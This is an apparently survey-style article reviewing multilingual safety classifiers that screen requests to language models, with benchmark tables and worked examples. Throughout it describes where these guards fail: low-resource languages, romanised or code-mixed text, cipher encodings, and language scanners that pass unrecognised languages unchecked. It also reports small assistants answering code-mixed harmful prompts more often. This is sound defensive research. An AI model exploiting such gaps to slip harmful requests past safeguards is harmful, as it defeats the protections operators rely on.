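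Kumar and colleagues used two open translation models and chose between them by language, which greatly affected translation quality. When GPT-4o graded translations of 1,725 requests, it rated 1,202 of TowerInstruct's Chinese translations entirely correct, compared with 636 of NLLB's. In Hindi, which TowerInstruct does not support, the counts were 7 for TowerInstruct and 1,470 for NLLB.

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the English examples with the types of harm they contained. The researchers settled disagreements using a larger Llama model and the dataset's original labels, then copied the resulting labels to the translations. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly outside English. The most common harms were non-violent crime and hate in WildGuardMix, and sexual crimes and sexual content in the real conversations.

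PolyGuard gives five outputs:

- whether the request is harmful
- which types of harm the request involves
- whether the assistant refused
- whether the answer is harmful
- which types of harm the answer involves

The separate output for refusals lets an operator distinguish a harmful request that the assistant declined from one it answered. The researchers trained versions with 0.5 billion, 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested them on PolyGuardPrompts, about 29,000 examples that GPT-4o translated from the test portion of WildGuardMix.

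| Task | PolyGuard, 7B | PolyGuard, 0.5B | Llama Guard 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (F1) | 87.1 | 83.8 | 68.0 |
| Harmful answer (F1) | 74.1 | 66.8 | 65.7 |
| Refusal (F1) | 83.6 | 81.4 | – |
| Harm types in request (exact match) | 80.9 | 77.0 | 72.0 |
| Harm types in answer (exact match) | 86.7 | 84.1 | 87.2 |

PolyGuard's lead was smaller on four other safety and toxicity benchmarks, where the 7B version averaged 74.9 and the best competitor 70.5. It was also uneven across languages. On a set of toxic Thai tweets, PolyGuard's recall was only 46%, although Thai is one of its training languages. Aegis-Defensive, a guard trained for English, reached 67%. The test measured only recall, so Aegis-Defensive may flag more text of every kind.

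### Why translated tests can inflate scores

Kumar and colleagues also trained PolyGuard on each kind of data separately. The table gives the results for the 7B version.

| Training data | PolyGuardPrompts (F1) | Four other benchmarks (F1) | Eight toxicity and safety sets (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

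Training on translations raised the score on PolyGuardPrompts, the translated test, by 20 points but did not raise scores on the four other benchmarks, even though there were more than three times as many translations as real conversations. Some of the gain probably comes from the shared English source, since PolyGuardPrompts and the translated training data both derive from WildGuardMix. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of translation, but either way, the PolyGuardPrompts score overstates how much the translations help elsewhere.

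Translation can inflate a score even when the training and test sets come from different English sources. Machine translations share habits of wording that users don't have, so translated test requests resemble a translation-trained guard's training data more than real requests do. A translated test also leaves out harms that have no English original. If its labels are copied from the English too, it can count the guard's mistakes as correct. Suppose a translator always turns "pick a lock" into the Hindi for "open a lock", and no filter catches it. The guard learns to label the Hindi question unsafe, the test counts that label as correct, and the guard blocks someone locked out of their own flat.

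Translation errors that don't repeat lower the score instead, because they add noise to the test. A translated test is still useful for checking whether a guard recognises familiar English harms in another language, but it is much weaker evidence about what people write in that language.

### Covering languages without training data

A developer who wants to cover 100 languages may not need training data in all of them. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guard on Aegis 2.0 in 13 languages, using English and machine translations into the other 12. To choose the languages, they translated a set of requests into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, a language model trained on text in all 100. They averaged the model's internal representations for each language and used the averages to group the languages into eight clusters. They then took one or two languages with plenty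 of resources from each cluster, on the theory that training in one language would help with the others in its cluster.

They tested the guard on six English test sets machine-translated into 11 low-resource languages that it had not trained on. The larger version's average F1 ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, about the same as in English. These averages are less impressive than they look because three of the six sets (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful requests. With no harmless requests to flag by mistake, F1 on those sets depends only on recall. On Aegis, which contains both kinds, F1 ranged from 78.0 to 84.4 in the 11 languages, compared with 85.2 in English. That is still good transfer to languages with no labelled training examples.

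The case for choosing languages by cluster is weaker. In six languages from the Indian cluster, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard scored only slightly higher than the Hindi-trained one, 85.8 to 85.1. A guard trained on both languages beat both of them in each cluster. Bansal and Mishra don't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random, so the benefit may come more from training on a variety of languages than from choosing them by cluster.

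*CultureGuard* also suggests that training on a wider variety of languages helps. It trained versions of its classifier on 2 to 12 languages and tested them in 17, including the training languages. Average F1 on requests was 79.1 with English and Hindi, 84.3 after adding Arabic and Japanese, and 85.3 with all 12. The non-English tests were again machine-translated.

Bansal and Mishra also used two datasets that reflect local norms and were not translated from English. On IndicSafe, which covers Indian languages, the two versions of CREST scored 80.5 and 81.8 on the original text and about 3 points more on an English translation. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, the smaller version scored 69.4, the larger one 56.8, and PolyGuard 75.7. The larger version did better on most of the translated tests, so an operator who relied on those would have picked the version that did worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope.

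### Matched harmless examples and degrees of harm

A classifier trained on translations of only harmful examples learns to treat the language itself as a sign of harm. An early version of HaloGuard was trained this way, and it classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers then paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for help with arson and a question about how investigators recognise it. They translated both into 46 languages, so that neither the language nor the vocabulary indicates the label.

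This reduced the problem but did not solve it. In the published results by language group, the smaller HaloGuard flagged 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in European languages and Hebrew, and 22.1% in English. The overall averages match those for the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, which include only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai, so the two high figures probably come only from machine-translated Hindi and Thai text. There are no results for the seven African languages in the training data.

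HaloGuard's developers blame the high rates partly on a shortage of harmful training examples in these two groups, where they made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data. But the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and the guard flagged only 22.5% of harmless requests in those languages. The developers also say they held out more data in the two weak groups, which remains a possible cause.

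Another way to handle doubtful cases is to give them their own label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard, intended for 119 languages, that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. An operator could use strict mode in one country and loose mode in another, which partly addresses differences in law and custom. But the setting applies to every topic at once, so an operator can't use strict mode for drugs and loose mode for religion.

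The evidence covers far fewer than 119 languages. The main multilingual test of requests is RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that native speakers wrote or annotated, according to Yang and colleagues. The results combine 30 of its languages into one average, which can hide a language where the guard does badly. Qwen's overall averages use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, so an operator, who has to choose a mode in advance, should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

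### Reasoning before the verdict

MrGuard writes a short explanation before it labels a request. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, with explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, proper formatting and explanations that supported the verdict. For the more local examples, it also rewarded explanations in the user's language.

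The training moved from easy to hard examples. To measure difficulty, the researchers translated each example back into English and compared its meaning with the original. They counted a similarity above 0.85 as easy, 0.7 to 0.85 as harder, and anything lower as hardest. Examples full of slang and local references tend to change most when translated back, so they came last. When the researchers checked the copied labels, they found that the labels on these examples were also the least certain.

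On RTP-LX, MrGuard had an F1 of 91.0 in its five training languages and 86.9 in French, Hindi and Swahili, which it was not trained on. On real conversations from WildChat, it scored 91.5 in the training languages and 92.7 in French, Hindi and Japanese. Yang and colleagues also report scores of 92 to 98 on three other benchmarks, but they counted every request in them as unsafe, so these scores depend only on recall. All five test sets contain text that native speakers wrote or annotated, so the results are better evidence of transfer than results from a machine-translated test.

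Reinforcement learning raised the average on RTP-LX from 84.1 to 89.3, and about 2 points of the gain depended on the easy-to-hard order. But every version tested wrote explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributes. Writing explanations also delays every answer, because the check runs first.

### Adapting examples to local culture

*CultureGuard* tries to make translated examples more relevant to the people who speak the language. A language model first picked out the quarter of the English examples tied to a particular culture. Another model rewrote them for each target culture, still in English. The fake Social Security card, for instance, became a fake Aadhaar card, India's identity document. A jury of four models relabelled the rewritten examples, and the developers kept only those whose label had not changed. Google's translation service then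 translated them.

Adaptation raised the average F1 across nine languages from 81.7 to 82.8. The table shows the scores on requests.

| Test set | Translation only | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| XSafety | 59.9 | 62.9 |
| Aya Red-teaming | 93.8 | 94.9 |
| MultiJail | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| CultureGuard's own test set | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| RTP-LX | 90.4 | 89.9 |

The largest gain was on PolyGuardPrompts, whose examples are machine translations without cultural adaptation. The score fell slightly on RTP-LX, which has native-speaker data. If adaptation mainly taught the guard about local harms, one would expect the opposite, so the benefit may come from more varied training examples. The method also rewrites examples in English under a fixed policy, so it adds local names and institutions but few of the slurs and wordplay that exist only in the target language.

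In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to ten South Asian languages by machine-translating CultureGuard's culturally adapted Hindi examples into Bengali, Tamil, Urdu and the others. The local content therefore all comes from an English-language rewrite for India, so Tamil speakers get the same references as Punjabi speakers.

IndicGuard's average F1 on requests was 0.88 in the ten languages, only about 0.01 lower than in English. It was 0.85 on the culturally adapted examples and 0.87 on general ones. Bramhecha and colleagues conclude that the adapted training data improved the guard, but their tables appear to report the same model's scores on different test examples. Those scores show that local content is harder to classify, but not whether training on it helped. In six languages absent from the training data, F1 ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to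 0.84 in Nepali. The main test set came from the same machine-translation process as the training data. This favours IndicGuard, including in the researchers' comparison with CultureGuard, where it led by about 0.06.

IndicGuard's reported false positive rate is also doubtful. The researchers tested it on XSTest, an English set of 250 safe requests that sound alarming and 200 unsafe ones. They report that it flagged 58.57% of the unsafe requests and none of the safe ones. Those percentages fit a test of 450 requests in which only one was labelled safe, so the evaluation probably mislabelled nearly all of the safe requests. The reported rates imply that IndicGuard flagged 263 requests. Only 200 are unsafe, so it must have flagged at least 63 of the 250 safe ones, a false positive rate of at least 25%.

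## Classifying from representations that languages share

The guards described so far learn from text in many languages, most of it translated. Another approach trains a classifier on the numbers that a language model computes as it reads a text. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages often produce similar numbers, so a classifier trained on English may also recognise harm in Portuguese or Telugu requests without translating them.

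### Embeddings and activations

An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a text as a point in space. Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction from the origin and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings of length 1, this equals the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. As a simplified example with two numbers per embedding, suppose "How do I kill aphids?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), its Portuguese translation (0.6, 0.8), and an English question about train tickets (0.8, −0.6). The similarity between the two versions of the aphid question is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the similarity between the two English questions is only 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

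Developers can produce this closeness deliberately by training a model on pairs of translations and penalising it when their embeddings are far apart. It also arises to some extent in ordinary language models. The fact that aphids damage roses is the same in every language, so a model that has to predict text in many languages can save capacity by storing it once. Researchers have used shared representations for decades. Bell and colleagues trace the idea from bilingual dictionaries through shared word embeddings to the sentence encoders of 2019, which let a classifier trained in one language work directly in others.

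A chat model splits a request into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. This doesn't produce a single embedding for the whole request, so researchers make one by averaging the activations over the tokens or using the last token's activations.

Harmless texts that share vocabulary with harmful ones may also have similar embeddings. A detector has to find a difference between them that holds across languages.

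### OmniGuard

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, a paper that appeared at a conference as *MULTIGUARD*, built a detector on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They first looked for the layer where languages align best. For each layer, they computed a score from English sentences eᵢ and their translations lᵢ:

U = average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j

The first term measures how similar translations are, and the second measures how similar unrelated sentences are. Subtracting the second corrects for layers that give all sentences similar activations. A layer that scores 0.95 for translations and 0.93 for unrelated sentences has a U of 0.02, while one that scores 0.80 and 0.30 has a U of 0.50. Across 53 languages, U peaked at layer 57 of 81.

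The researchers then took 2,800 English requests, half of them harmful, and translated them into other languages and into 20 artificial encodings of English, such as letter-substitution ciphers. They trained a small neural network on the layer-57 activations in 29 of the languages and eight of the encodings, and kept the remaining languages and encodings for testing. They did not change the language model itself.

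The check adds only the small network's computation, because the assistant already computes these activations when it reads the request. The small network took 0.04 seconds on a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard and 410 for PolyGuard. The comparison excludes the 70-billion-parameter model's own computation, which is fair only if the operator would have run that model on the request anyway. The model has to read even the requests that are blocked.

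Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard improved accuracy by 11.57% over the strongest baseline. That figure matches its lead in percentage points over PolyGuard: OmniGuard averaged 85.5% across 13 text benchmarks, and PolyGuard averaged 74.0%. But Aegis-Defensive averaged 80.4% on the same benchmarks, so OmniGuard led its best competitor by about 5 points.

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Artificial encodings |
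|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

Much of OmniGuard's lead over PolyGuard comes from the encodings, which few ordinary users write in. PolyGuard did better in high-resource languages. OmniGuard's main practical advantage is in low-resource languages, where it led both competitors by at least 6 points.

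Even that advantage may come partly from flagging more text. One baseline that flagged almost nothing scored below 1% on nine of the 13 benchmarks, so nearly all the texts in those nine must be harmful, and accuracy on them is just recall. On the four benchmarks that include a substantial share of harmless texts, PolyGuard averaged 75.3% and OmniGuard 73.4%.

The choice of layer made a clear difference. On those same four benchmarks, classifiers trained on layer 10, layer 75 and the last layer averaged between 59% and 68%. OmniGuard also tended to do better in languages where Llama was better at judging whether a text was positive or negative, so its coverage depends on how well the underlying model understands the language. The operator needs access to the model's activations, so OmniGuard can't be used with closed models available only through a provider's interface.

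### A codebook of harmful prompts

A separate embedding model avoids the need for access. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) compared each request with a fixed list of 13,811 unsafe English prompts, which they call a codebook. They took the prompts from a public dataset of attacks on language models and kept those that at least one of two guard models also judged unsafe. The score of a request x is its similarity to the closest prompt in the codebook:

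s(x) = max over c of f(x) · c

Here f(x) is the embedding of the request, c is the embedding of a codebook prompt, and all embeddings have length 1. The filter blocks the request if s(x) reaches a threshold. The filter requires no training beyond that of the embedding model.

Take a made-up codebook with two prompts, c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and a threshold of 0.9.

| Request | f(x) | f(x) · c₁ | f(x) · c₂ | s(x) | Verdict |
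|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese version of a codebook prompt | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | Blocked |
| Harmless question on a similar topic | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Allowed |
| Harmful request unlike any in the codebook | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 | Allowed |

The filter catches the Portuguese request even though the codebook is in English. It misses the third request, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also block the harmless question.

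Alanova and colleagues tested the filter in English and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of about 1% for three of their four test sets.

| Test set | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Recall, English | Recall, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-like attacks | 0.993 | 0.85–0.88 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| Prompts from the codebook's own dataset | 0.829 | 0.77–0.81 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
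| Varied harmful requests (Aegis 2.0) | 0.615 | 0.59–0.63 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

On template-like attacks, which reuse familiar wording, the English codebook works well in all three other languages. Translation may reduce performance even less than the first table indicates, because a second table in the paper gives AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for the same translated texts. The lower figures seem to have been calculated from yes-or-no verdicts at a single threshold. In one of the two Russian versions, for example, recall was 73.2% and the false positive rate was 0.1%. The AUC of such verdicts is the average of recall (0.732) and the true negative rate (0.999), or about 0.866, which matches the first table.

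The filter is close to useless on varied harmful requests, and it did no better in English than in translation, so the failure must lie mainly in the method. Similarity to known attacks is a poor measure of harm when the requests are ordinary questions on many subjects. Two other embedding models did no better. The codebook also contains no harmless prompts, so the filter cannot learn which similarities are harmless.

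Adding prompts to the codebook does not solve this. A new prompt can raise s(x) but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold a larger codebook flags more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. When the researchers used the whole codebook instead of a quarter of it, recall on English prompts from the codebook's own dataset rose from 95% to 98%, but the false positive rate rose from 63% to 80%.

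The same trade-off affects the study's most impressive result. When placed in front of three chat models, the filter cut successful attacks from that dataset by an average of 96.2%. In one Russian test, it must have blocked at least 209 of 500 harmful prompts, or 42%. Its recall there was only 22% at a 1% false positive rate, so the reduction came with a false positive rate above 1%. On the varied requests, the average reduction was 18.6%.

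### Learning a boundary instead

A classifier trained on both harmful and harmless examples can get better results from the same kind of embedding. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a toxicity detector built on sentence embeddings that are aligned across many languages. A version trained only on English and Spanish reached an AUC of 0.793, slightly above the 0.787 of MuTox, an earlier detector with training data in 28 more languages. Better-aligned embeddings apparently made up for having labels in fewer languages. The paper suggests that the approach could extend toxicity detection to more than 1,600 languages, but the full detector's labelled training data covers only 30.

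Researchers have also tried to identify which parts of a model's activations carry over between languages. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It selects features that are active more often in toxic English texts than in clean ones, then flags any text in which one of them is active. F1 exceeded 0.90 in English. The English features also worked well in Russian and French but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic, and they transferred better in the larger of two Qwen models. These scores are for the best layer, chosen after testing, so an operator should expect somewhat lower ones. An earlier test in five languages, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), found that training on the target language worked best and that relying on English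 features moderately reduced accuracy.

In both Qwen models, languages shared the most toxicity features in the middle layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found a similar pattern for safety features in Llama and Gemma models, but the safety signal was strongest in late layers. A developer who chooses a layer only by how well languages align, as Verma and colleagues did, may therefore lose some of the signal. They tested only four layers, which is too few to show how much.

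### Whether the signal survives in low-resource languages

If models answer harmful requests in low-resource languages because their activations don't represent the harm, a detector that reads those activations will fail too. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested this in three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

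They then averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference as a "harmfulness direction". A request's score is the dot product of its activations with that direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some where the model rarely refused. A detector can therefore catch harmful requests that the model would answer. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so a threshold set on high-resource languages can miss them. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the target language often helped correct this.

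Aziz and colleagues also built a classifier that reduces each request to ten numbers. It is much simpler than OmniGuard, but it matched or beat OmniGuard when they retrained OmniGuard on the same high-resource data. Results on new test sets depended on the model. The best classifier for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless requests let through) of 93.3% on MultiJail and 90.2% on an Indonesian safety set. For Llama, the ten-number classifier reached 76.5% and 71.3% on the same two sets.

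Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that such results depend on harmless examples that are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. They trained a simple classifier on English activations and tested it on machine translations into nine languages. In one condition, the harmless requests were everyday instructions unrelated to the harmful ones. In the other, the harmful and harmless requests both came from XSTest, whose harmless requests sound alarming. The table gives the AUC in five of the languages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

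| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Alarming but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The average drop was 0.017 in high-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed nearly the same pattern. The classifier seems to carry over a rough distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which is enough to separate a request for a weapon from one for a recipe. But in Amharic, it could barely separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

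Translation errors may account for part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how many short character sequences matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal scores, but Telugu's drop was five to ten times as large as the other two, so poor translation in general is unlikely to explain it. However, whether an XSTest request is harmful often depends on a single word, and mistranslating one word hardly changes the score for a whole set of requests.

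Another possible cause is the way models split words into tokens. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, which may leave little meaning in each token. But it uses slightly more tokens in Hindi than in Amharic, and Hindi's drop was only 0.069. The study covers nine languages, too few to separate these possible causes.

False alarms on harmless requests that sound harmful occur even within a single language. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested simple classifiers of the same type and found that they flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts. A threshold set on one dataset also did not transfer to another.

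The most pessimistic results come from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and wrote more local versions. The researchers then measured how much of the English signal remained:

retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in English, and r_ℓ is the same difference in the other language. For the corrected translations, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The share was negative in six combinations, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. The local versions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references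 do not explain the loss.

The model may distinguish harmful prompts even when the share is low. If r_en is (10, 0) and r_ℓ is (1, 5), the retained share is only 10%, but the difference in the second language is about half as large as in English. It mostly points in another direction, which a classifier trained on English would not detect but one trained on that language could.

The negative shares are harder to reconcile with the other two studies, which both found a usable signal in Amharic and Swahili when the harmless requests were easy. Training on English alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Balani and Panda also trained only on English. The studies used different prompts and read different layers, and either could explain it. Oppong and colleagues' main figures come from layer 16 in every model, while the other two studies chose a layer separately for each model.

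## Language detection, scripts and decision thresholds

A deployed safety check can give the wrong verdict even when its classifier is good at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, because the check also depends on other steps. Many systems identify the language of a message, choose a model or setting for that language, score the text, and compare the score with a threshold. A message that is short, misspelt or in an unexpected script can cause an error at any of these steps.

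### Identifying the language

A language identifier is a classifier that labels a text with a language, usually with a probability attached. Suppose a system uses one to choose which harm classifier to run, and it is right for 70% of a certain kind of message. If the harm classifier for the right language has a recall of 90% on these messages and the one for the wrong language has a recall of 40%, the system's recall is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%, or 75%, a loss that would not show up in a test of the harm classifier alone.

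Language identifiers have high reported accuracy on clean text in major languages. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) evaluated eight of them on material such as social media posts, speech transcripts and children's stories, and concluded that they struggle with noisy, informal and code-mixed text. Short messages are difficult because they contain little evidence of which language they are in. For example, "Gift" on its own could be the English word for a present or the German word for poison.

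Closely related languages share many words and even whole sentences. "Hvor er min hund?" (where is my dog?) is correct in both Danish and Norwegian. About 40,000 people in Switzerland speak Romansh, which has several varieties. According to *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026), existing multilingual identifiers either leave Romansh out or treat it as one language. Confusing two closely related languages may do little harm if the same classifier handles both. It matters more when a system mistakes Hindi in Latin letters for English and sends it to an English-only classifier.

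A standard identifier assigns one language label to every message, including code-mixed messages, for which no single label is right. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) also lists well-calibrated probabilities among the unsolved problems. Systems use these probabilities to decide whether they have recognised the language, so an overconfident identifier may never trigger the procedure for unknown languages.

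An operator can skip language detection by running one multilingual classifier on every request, unless they want a different threshold for each language.

### When the system does not recognise the language

When the system does not recognise a message's language, it can block the message, pass it, translate it or escalate it. Suppose 1,000 such messages arrive and ten are harmful. Blocking them all stops the ten but also turns away 990 harmless requests, many from people whose languages the system already serves badly. Passing them all leaves the assistant's own training and any output check as the only safeguards.

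Translation gives the classifier more familiar text, but many translation models require the source language as an input, and a language too rare for the identifier is probably difficult for the translator too. Escalating the message to a stronger model or a human reviewer takes time and money, and only helps if the model or reviewer can read the message.

Some software passes messages by default when it can't identify their language. Protect AI's *Language Scanner* lets an operator restrict requests to chosen languages, but if it detects no language above its threshold, it marks the request as valid and gives it a risk score of zero. An operator who allows only English because the harm classifier works only in English would therefore send that classifier some of the texts it is least able to classify.

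Google's Model Armor filters requests and answers for companies' AI applications. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026), the service used to skip a request if the language it detected differed from the one the customer had specified. Google stopped comparing the two languages in February 2026.

### One threshold in two languages

The last step, applying a decision threshold, can fail even when the system has identified the language correctly. Suppose a classifier's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.15. In language A, harmful texts average 0.80 and harmless ones 0.20. In language B, the averages are 0.55 and 0.15.

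| Language | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 98% | 2% |
| B | 0.50 | 63% | 1% |
| B | 0.35 | 91% | 9% |
| B | 0.25 | 98% | 25% |

In A, a threshold of 0.50 is two standard deviations below the average score for harmful texts, so the classifier catches about 98% of them if their scores are normally distributed. In B, the same threshold is only a third of a standard deviation below the average, so the classifier misses more than a third of harmful texts.

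Among 1,000 requests in B, 100 of them harmful, lowering the threshold to 0.35 reduces misses from 37 to 9 but raises false alarms from 9 to 82. Matching A's recall would mean flagging a quarter of all harmless requests. The average scores of harmful and harmless requests are 4 standard deviations apart in A but only 2.7 in B. Changing the threshold doesn't change that distance, so it only trades one kind of error for the other. Separating the two groups as well in B as in A would require a better classifier.

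A new threshold fully fixes the problem only when all the scores have shifted by the same amount. If the averages in B were 0.65 and 0.05, a threshold of 0.35 would give the same 98% and 2% as in A. An operator needs labelled examples of both harmful and harmless texts in a language to find out which problem it has.

Real models show both problems. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models (language models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question) on 17 types of task, including content safety, in 14 languages. For each model, they set a threshold at which 95% of accepted answers in English were correct. With the same thresholds, accuracy averaged 92.6% in the other languages and was 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate in Tamil was twice that in English.

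Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones fell from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil. Restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil therefore meant accepting only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English. New thresholds set with 50 labelled examples per language gave 93.7% accuracy on other examples, and those set with 500 gave 94.9%.

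The loss was far larger on some safety tasks. On toxic prompts translated by people, accuracy was 37 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English and 20 points lower in Thai. The average gap across all tasks may also be an underestimate, because a language model translated 21% of the non-English items. In a direct comparison, such translations were easier for the decision models than human translations in all 23 pairs of benchmark and language.

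The right threshold can vary widely between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that one model kept its errors within 5% on a test of assistant commands at a threshold of 0.52 in English, but that this threshold ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set thresholds on 1,000 English assistant commands and applied them to 51 other language versions. The 95% guarantee did not carry over, even though average calibration error stayed low, and the paper recommends a calibration sample in every language. Neither result is about harm, but harm classifiers turn scores into decisions in the same way.

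### The same language in Latin letters

Many people type Bangla, Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters. Romanised spelling is rarely standardised, so one word can have several forms, and a classifier's training data may include few of them.

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on the same 1,351 unsafe prompts in Bangla, in romanised Bangla and in a mixed version. A language model romanised the text, and the mixed version replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table gives recall.

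| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 39.9% | 48.2% |
| PolyGuard | 67.3% | 64.8% | 39.6% |
| IndicGuard | 69.7% | 67.7% | 37.1% |

IndicGuard was trained on Bangla data, but its recall nearly halved when the same prompts were written in a different script. Mixing lowered each guard's recall by no more than three points. Some of the misses reflect differences in policy, because 314 of the prompts are offensive remarks that don't ask for harmful help, and some guards treat such remarks as safe. Policy can't explain the differences between scripts, because the prompts are the same in each.

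Kabir and colleagues also trained a small classifier on all three forms, and it missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in each. The test is a weaker measure of false positives, because 576 of its 698 safe prompts are product complaints built from templates, which should be easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

Romanisation affects other tasks too. In *Script Gap* (2025), five language models sorted health messages by urgency, and their average F1 was 5.4 points lower when the same messages were written in Latin letters. Llama Guard's higher recall on romanised Bangla is one exception to this pattern. Another comes from *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), which found models' verdicts more stable on romanised Urdu than on Urdu script. That comparison uses only one dataset for each script, and one of the two is labelled for emotion instead of harm.

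The evidence on code-mixing is also inconsistent. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, found that three small assistants gave harmful answers more often to code-mixed prompts than to English ones. The average rates were 68% for code-mixed prompts and 9% for English in the first model, 72% and 18% in the second, and 49% and 28% in the third. These models answered the prompts, whereas the guards in the Bangla test only classified them, so the two results don't directly conflict.

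A good score on mixed text can also be misleading. *PolyRoute* (2026) tested models that sort requests by type. One model built on an English base scored 96.2% on romanised and code-mixed text but 73.6% on text in native scripts. The English words in the mixed text may have been enough for it to classify those requests. Operators therefore need separate scores for the two kinds of text.

### A guard for six forms of Bangla

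Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, built a guard for standard Bangla, romanised Bangla, romanised Bangla with English nouns, Bangla script with English nouns, misspelt Bangla and regional dialect. It keeps the original message and adds four processed versions:

- one with cleaned-up characters and punctuation
- one with Bangla equivalents for common romanised words
- one that marks which parts are in which script
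- one with standard spellings for common misspellings

A simple statistical classifier uses all five to estimate the probabilities that the request is unsafe, safe, or sensitive but safe. The guard refuses if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the request for review if no label has a probability above 0.55. Hassan and Hossain also offer a refusal threshold of 0.35 for operators who want higher recall, but they ran their main tests at 0.43.

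The dataset has 2,366 prompts. All the forms except dialect come from rule-based changes to 482 standard Bangla prompts. The table compares the guard with two general guards.

| Guard | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5% | 20.0% |
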